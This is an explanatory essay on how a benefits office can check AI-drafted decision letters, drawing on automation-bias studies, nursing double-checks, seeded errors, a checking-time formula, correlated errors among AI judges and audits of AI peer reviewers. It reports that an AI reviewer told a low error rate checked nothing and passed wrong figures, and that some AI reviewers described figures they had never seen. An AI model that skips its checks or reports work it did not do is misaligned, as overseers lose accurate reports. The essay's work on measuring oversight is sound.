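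*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how well people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing its two most likely answers helped people considerably on the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the others. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. If an office lets AI handle easy letters and sends the difficult ones to a caseworker with the AI draft attached, it may lose much of the benefit of asking the caseworker.

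In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings to be careful had weak and mixed effects. Explanations could even make people rely more on wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Links to sources and descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. General AI training may also have limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had received AI training and could choose whether to consult a model, and Sánchez reports that wrong advice still misled them.

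The office should therefore replace the "AI can make mistakes" banner with information that helps a caseworker find errors. It could put a link to the bank statement beside the savings figure, and tell her that the system often gives the wrong appeal deadline for letters dated at the end of a month.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

The experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment noticed many planted errors but seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Leaving their scores unchanged was mostly harmless because they had already scored the videos themselves. An expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw an AI score of 1 could reject the AI score by keeping the 4.

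The draft letter goes out unless the caseworker changes it, so an error that she notices but leaves alone reaches the claimant. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Someone can doubt a figure, fail to find the document needed to check it, and use the figure anyway.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for the main US food-benefit programme. In one design, an AI system flags suspicious cases for a person to correct, and ordinary reviewers can still pick up the unflagged cases. If the person fails to correct a flagged case, nobody looks at it again. Failed corrections therefore do more harm than missed flags, although the difference is small. In the simulation, 24 jurisdictions would meet the error target if people corrected fewer flagged errors, compared with 25 if the AI system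 detected fewer errors. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. The office could easily avoid the problem by having its software hold every flagged letter until someone corrects it or records which document shows that it was right.

### When the second checker knows the first answer

Hospitals have used *double-checking* for decades: a second nurse checks a medicine before the first one gives it. A check is *independent* if the checker has not seen the first result or the reasoning behind it, and if the check is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. If the first nurse says "this is 5 millilitres of morphine, can you check it?", the second nurse's check is *primed*, because she knows what to expect.

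In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines and gave detailed instructions for doing it. Nurses completed a double-check for more than 93% of the 3,563 doses that required one, but only 36 of those doses (1%) got a fully independent check. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The observers compared each dose with the patient's records and counted every departure from the prescription or procedure, however minor. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for the type of patient, nurse and medicine.

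Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. A manager who looked only at the signatures would have thought the policy was working very well. The observers saw too few independent checks to tell whether they would have worked better. A broader review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, also found too little evidence that double checking works better than a single check, and noted that most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

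A randomised simulation published in 2026 tested independent checks by having pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepare medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses who checked alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently found 77.7%. If two nurses each missed 33.7% of errors for unrelated reasons, both would miss only 11.4% (0.337²), and together they would find 88.6%. The pairs found fewer, which suggests that both nurses tended to miss the same errors or that some nurses tried less hard when they had a partner.

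Less experienced nurses seemed to relax when a second nurse would check after them. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair, and their pairs did no better than single nurses. For experienced nurses, double-checking raised the share of errors found from 63.2% to 82.5%. The double-check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

A caseworker who reads the AI draft before the claimant's file is in the same position as the second nurse. The draft refuses the claim because of savings above the limit, so she looks for those savings in the file. She finds £17,200 in the bank statement and may stop there, without reading the note that £3,000 belongs to the claimant's sister. Having a second caseworker read the same draft would add a signature but might not make her office much more likely to catch the error.

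### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same pattern among newly trained airport screeners. People who seldom find anything need stronger evidence before they report a find, and they stop looking sooner.

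*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label images. In one experiment where 10% of the images contained the target, they missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's answers usually reduced errors, but not when most people were wrong. If each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote among seven people will miss about 61%.

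These experiments used pictures, so applying them to letters is an inference, but they suggest that the office should not count on EduPanel's 44%. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores (28%), and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their main set of suggestions wrong, whereas the office's error rate is 3%. If five caseworkers share the letters equally, each will read 200 a week, of which about six will be wrong and perhaps two will contain the same kind of mistake.

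The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. Suppose a new model makes only three errors in 1,000 letters. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, caseworkers would catch one error and flag about 100 correct letters. After a few weeks, many would reasonably conclude that their suspicions are nearly always wrong and stop raising them. Even if caseworkers then missed all three errors, claimants would be better off than when 17 escaped, but the office could not attribute the improvement to human review.

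### Planting errors to measure checkers

The office cannot calculate a hit rate from its normal work because it does not know which errors its caseworkers missed. It can measure the rate by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, among the letters. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Seeded errors also provide an estimate of how many real errors there were:

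real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of seeded errors caught

If caseworkers catch 44% of the seeded errors and 13 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 13 ÷ 0.44, or about 30. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If a programmer plants obviously wrong amounts, caseworkers will catch more of them, and the office will underestimate how many real errors they miss. The office should seed copies of mistakes its system made during the trial, in about the same proportions.

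A test of how well people find errors should also report the results by type of error. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared a strong painkiller in a room with planted hazards. They dealt correctly with a median of six out of eight items, but only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy. Nurses were better at checking expiry dates, while doctors were more likely to notice the allergy. A single average would have hidden how often staff missed the allergy and which profession was more likely to catch it.

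A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of one caseworker's hit rate. If she catches nine out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 65%. With 200 seeded errors across the whole team, the office would know the team's rate to within about seven percentage points. It could reach 200 in five months by planting ten a week, or sooner by planting more during the trial.

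The software must prevent any seeded letter from reaching a claimant. Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not where. The office should also count false alarms, because otherwise caseworkers could protect their scores by flagging everything. There is good evidence that seeding can measure how well checkers find errors, since Dong and colleagues and the nursing simulation both relied on it. It is unproven whether seeding makes people more careful with office documents.

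### Working conditions that help

For refusals and reductions, the caseworker should read the file and record her own decision before the software shows her the draft. She would then have to explain any disagreement to herself, and could no longer accept the draft without forming her own view. The best direct evidence comes from a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, including one that asked for their own choice first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but people liked those designs least. The nursing evidence also supports the rule, but nobody appears to have tested it on decision letters.

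Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not make up for missing knowledge. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 28 doctors diagnosed five patients each, then saw an AI model's ten suggestions, and finally saw its reasoning. Doctors who were not blood specialists improved considerably, but specialists did not. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the doctors rarely improved, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help them. A new caseworker who decides first may still be wrong, so the office should give the difficult refusals to experienced staff.

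This rule also uses up most of the time the AI system was meant to save, which is a reason to limit it to letters that can do serious harm. Caseworkers then need to actually be given the time for it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks when they were busy, when colleagues interrupted them and when no second nurse was free. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the system was likely to get wrong.

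The evidence that pressure harms checking is therefore consistent, but most of it concerns whether people do the check at all. It does not show how many more errors a caseworker would find with an extra minute, and the nurses in Sydney spent more than six minutes on checks that made no measurable difference. The office should protect the caseworkers' time by forbidding interruptions and setting a daily maximum, but it should also apply the rule on deciding first.

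Caseworkers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Someone who passes a wrong letter normally hears nothing, and may become more confident with every mistake. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Zhao and colleagues report that feedback made nurses more likely to carry out their double-checks, but the studies were few and inconsistent, and they did not show that the nurses found more errors.

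The office could have every caseworker begin the week by checking 20 old letters, half of them wrong, and give her the answers as soon as she finishes. This would take an hour or two, and might also slow the loss of skill that comes from reading drafts instead of writing them. When a claimant wins an appeal, the caseworker who approved the refusal should see the tribunal's reasons and the file as it was when she approved it.

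## How much to check, and what machines can check

Even if the office protects its caseworkers' time for checking, it has to decide how much of that time to use. At ten minutes a letter, checking all 1,000 takes nearly five full-time caseworkers, which may be more than the office saves by having an AI system write them. The office could check faster, check fewer letters or have machines do some of the checking.

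### Whether checking stays expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of producing work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

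The delay before an error shows matters because whoever approves the work must answer for it until then. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show. Experienced experts are better at foreseeing the outcome, but they also charge more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

Catalini and colleagues' premise that verification depends on human time is partly true by definition. They count checking as execution, not verification, once people can measure whether the work is correct, for example with a test that a program passes or fails. Automatic checks therefore cannot refute the premise and can only reduce the amount of work it applies to.

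The amount people need to check is shrinking fast for software with an exact specification. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, in 102 days for less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus some rented computers. People still had to send the agents 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI agent that already had a formal specification used almost no extra computing when it also had to produce a machine-checked proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine verification makes fast AI development productive instead of slowing it down. But somebody has to supply the specification. Much mathematics still reaches referees as ordinary prose, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls verification "the expensive step" in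 that field.

The volume of work matters as well as the effort each check takes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that people can properly review the work only while the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within their available time. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed team of reviewers is enough for only 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The benefits office receives roughly the same number of claims whoever drafts its letters, so it can probably keep up by hiring. The dates and sums in its letters are also easy to check by program. Catalini and colleagues' premise fits the office's refusals best, because an experienced person has to judge the reasons and a tribunal may take months to show that she was wrong.

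### How long to spend on a letter

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long someone should check a draft to keep the total time as low as possible, including the time that escaped errors cost later. The mathematics comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in the 1940s. It needs four quantities:

- q, the share of drafts that contain an error. For the office this is 3%.
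- k, the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes.
- R, the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it, here 10 minutes.
- c, the time an escaped error costs later, here 600 minutes.

If a caseworker searches steadily for V minutes, her chance of finding an error that is there is 1 − e^(−V/k). That makes 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten. Another minute of checking costs one minute. It saves c − R minutes if she finds an error in it, so the expected saving per minute is:

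q × (c − R) × e^(−V/k) ÷ k

At the start, when V is zero, this is q(c − R)/k. Checking is worthwhile only if that is more than one, so q must be above k/(c − R). For the office, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%, well below its error rate of 3%.

The saving shrinks as the caseworker goes on, because she would probably have found an error by now. She should stop when another minute saves only a minute:

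V = k × ln(q ÷ threshold) = 5 × ln(3% ÷ 0.85%) ≈ 6.3 minutes

Checking 1,000 letters this way would take about 105 hours a week, or three full-time caseworkers. They would find 72% of the errors, so 8 or 9 wrong letters would be sent instead of 30. Checking each letter for ten minutes would take another 61 hours and catch four or five more errors, which would save only about 43 hours of later work.

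These results depend heavily on c, and so on whose losses the office counts. If it counts only the hour its own staff need to correct a letter, the threshold rises to 10% and, under the formula, every letter should go out unchecked. If it counts 100 hours for a claimant who loses her right to appeal, the formula gives about 18 minutes of checking per letter, and fewer than one error a week gets through. Catalini and colleagues predict that organisations will spend little on verification when nobody makes them pay for the harm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows a similar conflict inside organisations, where handing a task to an AI system can benefit the worker while harming the institution. For example, a caseworker who skips a check saves her own time, but someone else bears the harm from an error.

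### Better drafts and wrong beliefs about them

Suppose a new version of the drafting system makes errors in only 1% of letters. Under the formula, the caseworker now spends about 50 seconds on each letter, and the week's checking falls from 105 hours to 14. But 8 or 9 wrong letters still get through, because she stops checking a letter when the remaining risk of an error falls to 0.85%. That threshold depends on k, R and c, not on how good the drafts are. Fewer wrong letters get through only if the system's error rate falls below 0.85%, and the formula then has her do no checking.

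The office can reduce escapes by making errors quicker to find. If links from each claim to the supporting document halved k to 2.5 minutes, checking would take 82 hours a week instead of 105 and only about four errors would escape. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific papers. An author structures an argument only once, but every reader who checks a badly structured argument has to reconstruct it.

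The formula also gives the loss when caseworkers misjudge the error rate. If they believe it is 1% when it is really 3%, they save 92 hours of checking a week but let 25 wrong letters through, 17 more than if they had known the true rate. Those 17 errors result in a loss of 167 hours, so the net loss is 75 hours. If they believe the rate is 9%, they spend 92 extra hours checking and prevent about six errors, for a net loss of 36 hours. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of three therefore loses about twice as many hours as overestimating it by the same factor. It is also harder to notice, because the office sees the saved hours at once and the errors later.

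This difference disappears when the mistake is large enough that the caseworkers stop checking entirely. If they believed the rate was 0.3%, they would check nothing and the office would lose about 106 hours a week. If they believed it was 30%, the office would lose about 117.

Lijo tested an AI reviewer for over-trust. The reviewer checked short financial briefs by looking up figures in company filings, and 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, no errors got through in 40 drafts. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and nine went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

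The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is not evidence about people. But it suggests that the office should leave praise of the drafting system out of an AI checker's instructions. Under the formula, the reviewer should adjust its effort gradually, but in a related test with true error rates from 2% upwards, it looked up either every figure or none in 96% of its reviews.

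### When the formula fails

Lijo's formula assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that every repair is correct. It also assumes that the checker knows the error rate, cares about later costs as much as her own time, and spends the planned time on every draft. The result changes little if she stops at the first error she finds. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would add to her work.

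The more important assumption in the formula is that anyone who looks for long enough can find every error. But the EduPanel experts missed the error about cell division, and a caseworker who does not know that a sister's money may not count as savings would likewise gain nothing from another ten minutes of checking. When Lijo tried search curves of other shapes, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, although over-trust still never improved the work.

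The formula also holds k constant as errors become rare, but people are worse at finding rare errors. If the improved system makes errors in 1% of letters and caseworkers take ten minutes to find one instead of five, the threshold rises to 1.7%. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so all ten errors go uncaught. The improved system would let through slightly more errors than the old one.

The office should therefore treat 6.3 minutes as a starting point. During its trial, it could plant errors in the letters, give caseworkers three, six or ten minutes a letter, and record how many of the errors they find. It could then estimate k for each kind of error and see where extra time stops helping.

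### When checking can stop

If a new system seems to make errors in fewer than 0.85% of letters, the office may want to stop checking them, but it would first need to audit a random sample thoroughly. If the true error rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in n letters would be (1 − 0.0085)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 352. So after 352 letters without an error, the office could be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. For other low thresholds, dividing three by the threshold gives the approximate number of letters needed.

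That number assumes the auditor finds every error. An auditor who finds 72% of errors would need about 490 clean letters. The result also applies only to the kind of letter she audited and the version of the system that wrote it. A system that is good enough will often fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.4%, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the 352 letters is wrong. The office would then need a larger sample that allowed for a few errors.

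Sometimes the evidence justifies stopping review. The AI drafter in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Given the costs in that experiment, 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify stopping the review. Drafting with one model and reviewing with another cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and the review caught nothing.

### Every letter, a random sample or flagged letters only

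The office could check every letter, a random sample, or only those that a program flags as suspicious. Suppose the program flags 200 of the 1,000 letters, including 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The error rate among flagged letters is 12%, so by Lijo's formula each should get about 13 minutes of checking. The table compares this with checking a random sample of the same size and with checking every letter.

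| What caseworkers check | Hours a week | Wrong letters caught | Wrong letters that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 letters, 6.3 minutes each | 105 | 21 or 22 | 8 or 9 |
| A random 200, 13 minutes each | 44 | 5 or 6 | 24 or 25 |
| The 200 flagged letters, 13 minutes each | 44 | 22 | 8 |

Caseworkers who check every letter can catch any kind of error, including one nobody expected. But they still miss errors, because each check is short and seeing mostly correct letters makes them less alert.

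A random sample stops few errors, because nobody reads the other 800 letters. But the office can use it to estimate how often the system is wrong, provided that someone checks the sampled letters carefully. If the office finds 12 errors in 400 letters, the true rate is probably between about 1.5% and 5%. As with tests on beef patties, sampling is slow to reveal rare problems.

Checking only the flagged letters is the best of these choices if the program is as good as the example assumes. The six errors it missed are spread over 800 unflagged letters, a rate of 0.75%, which is just below the threshold for checking. But if it flagged only 15 of the 30 wrong letters, the caseworkers would miss the other 15 however carefully they read the flagged ones. They would also have no way of knowing this, because they would read only flagged letters.

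The office should therefore also check a random sample of the letters that the program passes without flagging. Checking fifty letters a week, at ten minutes each, would take about eight hours. Over a year, the sample would contain about 20 errors if the program worked as expected and about 49 if it caught only half of all errors, a difference large enough to notice. Catalini and colleagues regard some sampling as unavoidable because AI output can grow faster than the supply of experts.

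### Risk and reversibility

A single value of c ignores large differences between letters. Suppose 800 of the week's letters award the full amount and 200 refuse or reduce a payment, and that both kinds have a 3% error rate. If a wrong award takes two hours to correct, the threshold is about 4.5%, which is above the error rate, so caseworkers should not check awards one by one. If a wrong refusal takes 50 hours, it is worth spending about 14 minutes checking each refusal. Those checks would take 48 hours a week, and caseworkers would miss only about one wrong refusal every three weeks.

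About 24 wrong awards would still go out each week. This is tolerable only if someone finds them soon and the office can reverse them. A claimant may report that a payment is missing, but she may not know that she was entitled to £10 more. An overpayment can go unnoticed for a year and leave her with a debt she cannot repay. The office should therefore be able to say who would find an error, and how soon, before it treats that error as reversible.

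Some harms can't sensibly be measured in minutes. Under Lijo's formula, one claimant losing her home counts the same as many small delays that add up to the same number of hours. The office can instead require a caseworker to read the file before any refusal goes out, even if a later audit puts the error rate below the threshold.

### What rules can check

The office should run the rule-based checks from its reference list on every letter, as laboratories do with autoverification, because each extra check takes almost no work. If these checks removed half of the errors, 1.5% of letters would still be wrong. Under the formula, caseworkers would then spend about 48 hours a week instead of 105, and 8 or 9 errors would still escape. If they kept spending 6.3 minutes on each letter, only about four would escape. In practice, the remaining errors would mostly be wrong reasons, which take longer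 to find than wrong dates, so the office should not assume that caseworkers can work faster.

A rule can itself be wrong, and having two people write it separately gives less protection than it seems to. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 students at two universities who each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each ran on a million random test cases. All the programs were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

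Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

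Shared errors make a second version of a program less valuable, but not worthless. If the guidance says "one month" without explaining how to count it, two programmers may both code it as 30 days. The office would gain more from clarifying the guidance than from paying a third programmer.

### A second AI system as judge

An AI system can also check parts of a letter that no exact rule covers. The office could give it the letter, the claimant's file and the benefit rules, and ask whether the evidence supports the refusal. Researchers call an AI model used this way a *judge*. A judge might flag the note about the sister's £3,000, which a calculation of dates or sums would miss.

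It may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the letter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

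A larger panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine AI judges with an r of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the average correlation between errors by three companies' models was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

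These results support Catalini and colleagues' warning that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. But human checkers also share errors with one another and with AI systems, so the results are not a reason to do without AI judges. Naito rightly objects that someone has to verify a verifier that can make mistakes. The office can do this by planting errors, as it does to measure its caseworkers.

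*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) finds that a different kind of check adds the most value when AI judges disagree. One existing system runs a logic program when five models split three to two. The office could similarly send a letter to a caseworker whenever two AI judges disagree. She would not see letters that both judges got wrong, so the random sample should include some letters that both approved.

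### What AI checkers catch

AI checkers can miss most of the errors in a document. In the audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and asked two AI models to review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the manuscript, so a careful reader could have found it. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers, figures and claims. With the ordinary instructions, they caught none of the errors in which a stated trend ran opposite to the results. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

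The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were about two years old by the end of 2026. Newer models have done much better on similar tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed checking instructions. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that run calculations and retrieve cited papers. The table shows the share of errors each found.

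| AI reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

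Given the same short request, the best model found about five times as many errors as the worst, so the office cannot assume that any recent model is good enough. Detailed instructions helped most where the model was weakest. Requiring the AI to retrieve cited papers also worked better than leaving it optional. In astrophysics, Claude Code, an AI agent that could have downloaded the papers but never did, found 26.7% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, which had to retrieve them, found 46.7%. Retrieval made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

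For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were clearly false. Their objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Another panel of AI models judged most of the results, with a human check on only one paper, so errors that models share may have affected the scores.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. Even when models' errors are correlated, one may find a problem that another missed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An AI checker would therefore need the office's list of what each letter should cover.

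Pooling every system's comments creates more reading, which Litvak did not measure. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers to find 71 planted errors. Some of its other comments probably identified real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

Checking a paper differs from checking a letter against a file, so these percentages don't predict how an AI checker would perform in the benefits office. Lijo's reviewer had an easier task with an exact reference, and it corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. The office could use the 20 documented letters from its old files for a first test, and then plant a few hundred errors for a proper estimate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* suggests a sensible way to choose between checkers. The office would first decide what share of correct letters it can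 accept being flagged, for instance 5%, and then choose the checker that catches the most wrong letters within that limit.

Machine checking also costs money. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to two to four times that of the agent alone. The cost would hardly matter for letters, since Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents for a whole scientific paper, far less than six minutes of a caseworker's time.

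The office could have programs check every amount, date and cited rule. An AI judge from a different company than the drafting model would then compare each letter with the file and the list of required contents, without seeing the drafting system's reasoning. Caseworkers would check the awards that either the programs or the judge flags, plus the random sample of those that pass both, and the rest would go out. For refusals and reductions, the caseworker would still record her own decision before seeing the draft or the AI judge's objections.

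## What happens when an error is found

A caseworker finds that a refusal letter posted on Monday gives the claimant two months to appeal, when the law allows one. She can fix that letter in ten minutes by phoning the claimant, sending the correct date and noting the change on the file. This *correction* doesn't change the drafting system. If a line in the system's instructions produced the wrong deadline, every refusal drafted since that line changed may contain it. A *fault response* means fixing whatever produced the error and finding the other letters it affected.

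The office should correct errors at once, whatever the cause. A fault response is much more disruptive, because it can mean halting 1,000 letters a week, and one wrong letter rarely shows whether that is necessary. The caseworker should therefore log each correction with the kind of error, the type of letter and the version of the system that wrote it. Before deployment, the office can decide what pattern in that log, or in an audit, will trigger a fault response.

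### Setting the trigger

Suppose an auditor spends about 17 hours a week comparing 100 randomly chosen sent letters with their files. If caseworkers check drafts for as long as Lijo's formula recommends, about 0.85% of sent letters will be wrong, so the auditor will usually find one wrong letter or none. Occasionally she will find two or three by chance, so the office needs to set a number of wrong letters above which chance is no longer a good explanation.

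Manufacturers have calculated such numbers since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for the Bell telephone companies, introduced the *control limit*. It usually lies three standard deviations above the average. For a sample of n letters with an expected error rate of p:

limit = np + 3 × √(np(1 − p))

With n = 100 and p = 0.85%, the average is 0.85 wrong letters and the limit is about 3.6, so the office would stop the system if four or more were wrong. At the expected rate, this would happen by chance in about 1% of weeks. If a fault raised the rate to 5%, the auditor would find four or more in about 74% of weeks.

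That leaves a 26% chance of missing the fault in its first week. If two weeks pass before anyone notices, about 100 wrong letters will have gone out, and the office may have to re-read all 2,000 to find them. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but would also stop the system more often when there is no fault.

| Wrong letters in 100 that stop the system | False stops at the expected 0.85% | Chance of a stop each week at 2% | Chance of a stop each week at 5% |
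|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 21% of weeks (about 11 a year) | 60% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 5% of weeks (about 3 a year) | 32% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 1% of weeks (one every two years) | 14% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% of weeks (one every 11 years) | 5% | 56% |

With a threshold of two, the office would stop nearly once a month with nothing wrong, and staff would soon treat stops as a nuisance. A threshold of three might suit an office that can easily manage without the system for a few days. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the auditor has to read more letters. If she read 200 and the office stopped at six errors, false stops would occur in fewer than 1% of weeks, and the chance of catching a 5% error rate in its first week would rise to 94%. The extra reading would take another 17 hours a week.

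A small fault can do more damage than a large one because it can go undetected for longer. With a threshold of four, a system with a 2% error rate runs for seven weeks on average before it is stopped, and sends about 140 wrong letters. At a 5% error rate, it sends about 67 on average. The office could add a slower trigger: if four weeks of audits together find eight or more wrong letters, the head of decisions investigates while the system keeps running. This would happen by chance in about 2% of four-week periods at the expected error rate, and in about 55% at a 2% error rate.

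All these figures assume that the auditor finds every error in the letters she reads. If she finds only 72%, as caseworkers do under Lijo's formula, the chance of a stop in the first week at a 5% error rate falls from 74% to 49%. She therefore needs more time per letter than the caseworkers have.

The office's programs also check every letter before release, so they can signal a problem sooner than the audit. If the date check normally holds five letters a day and holds 60 on a Tuesday, something has changed, and the office doesn't need to wait for Friday's audit to respond. Some events should start a fault response without any counting, such as two letters with the same wrong deadline, a letter that contains another claimant's bank details, or the discovery that the supplier changed the model without notice.

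### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty system that took 45 minutes to stop. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the function that signalled to this program when an order was complete, and they had not retested the program. When trading opened on 1 August, some customer orders triggered the old program,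 which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. It produced about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

An hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems began sending a group of staff what came to 97 emails about an error, with the old program's name in them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading started, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the trading system, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies.

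Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then ran the old program too and made the same error as the eighth.

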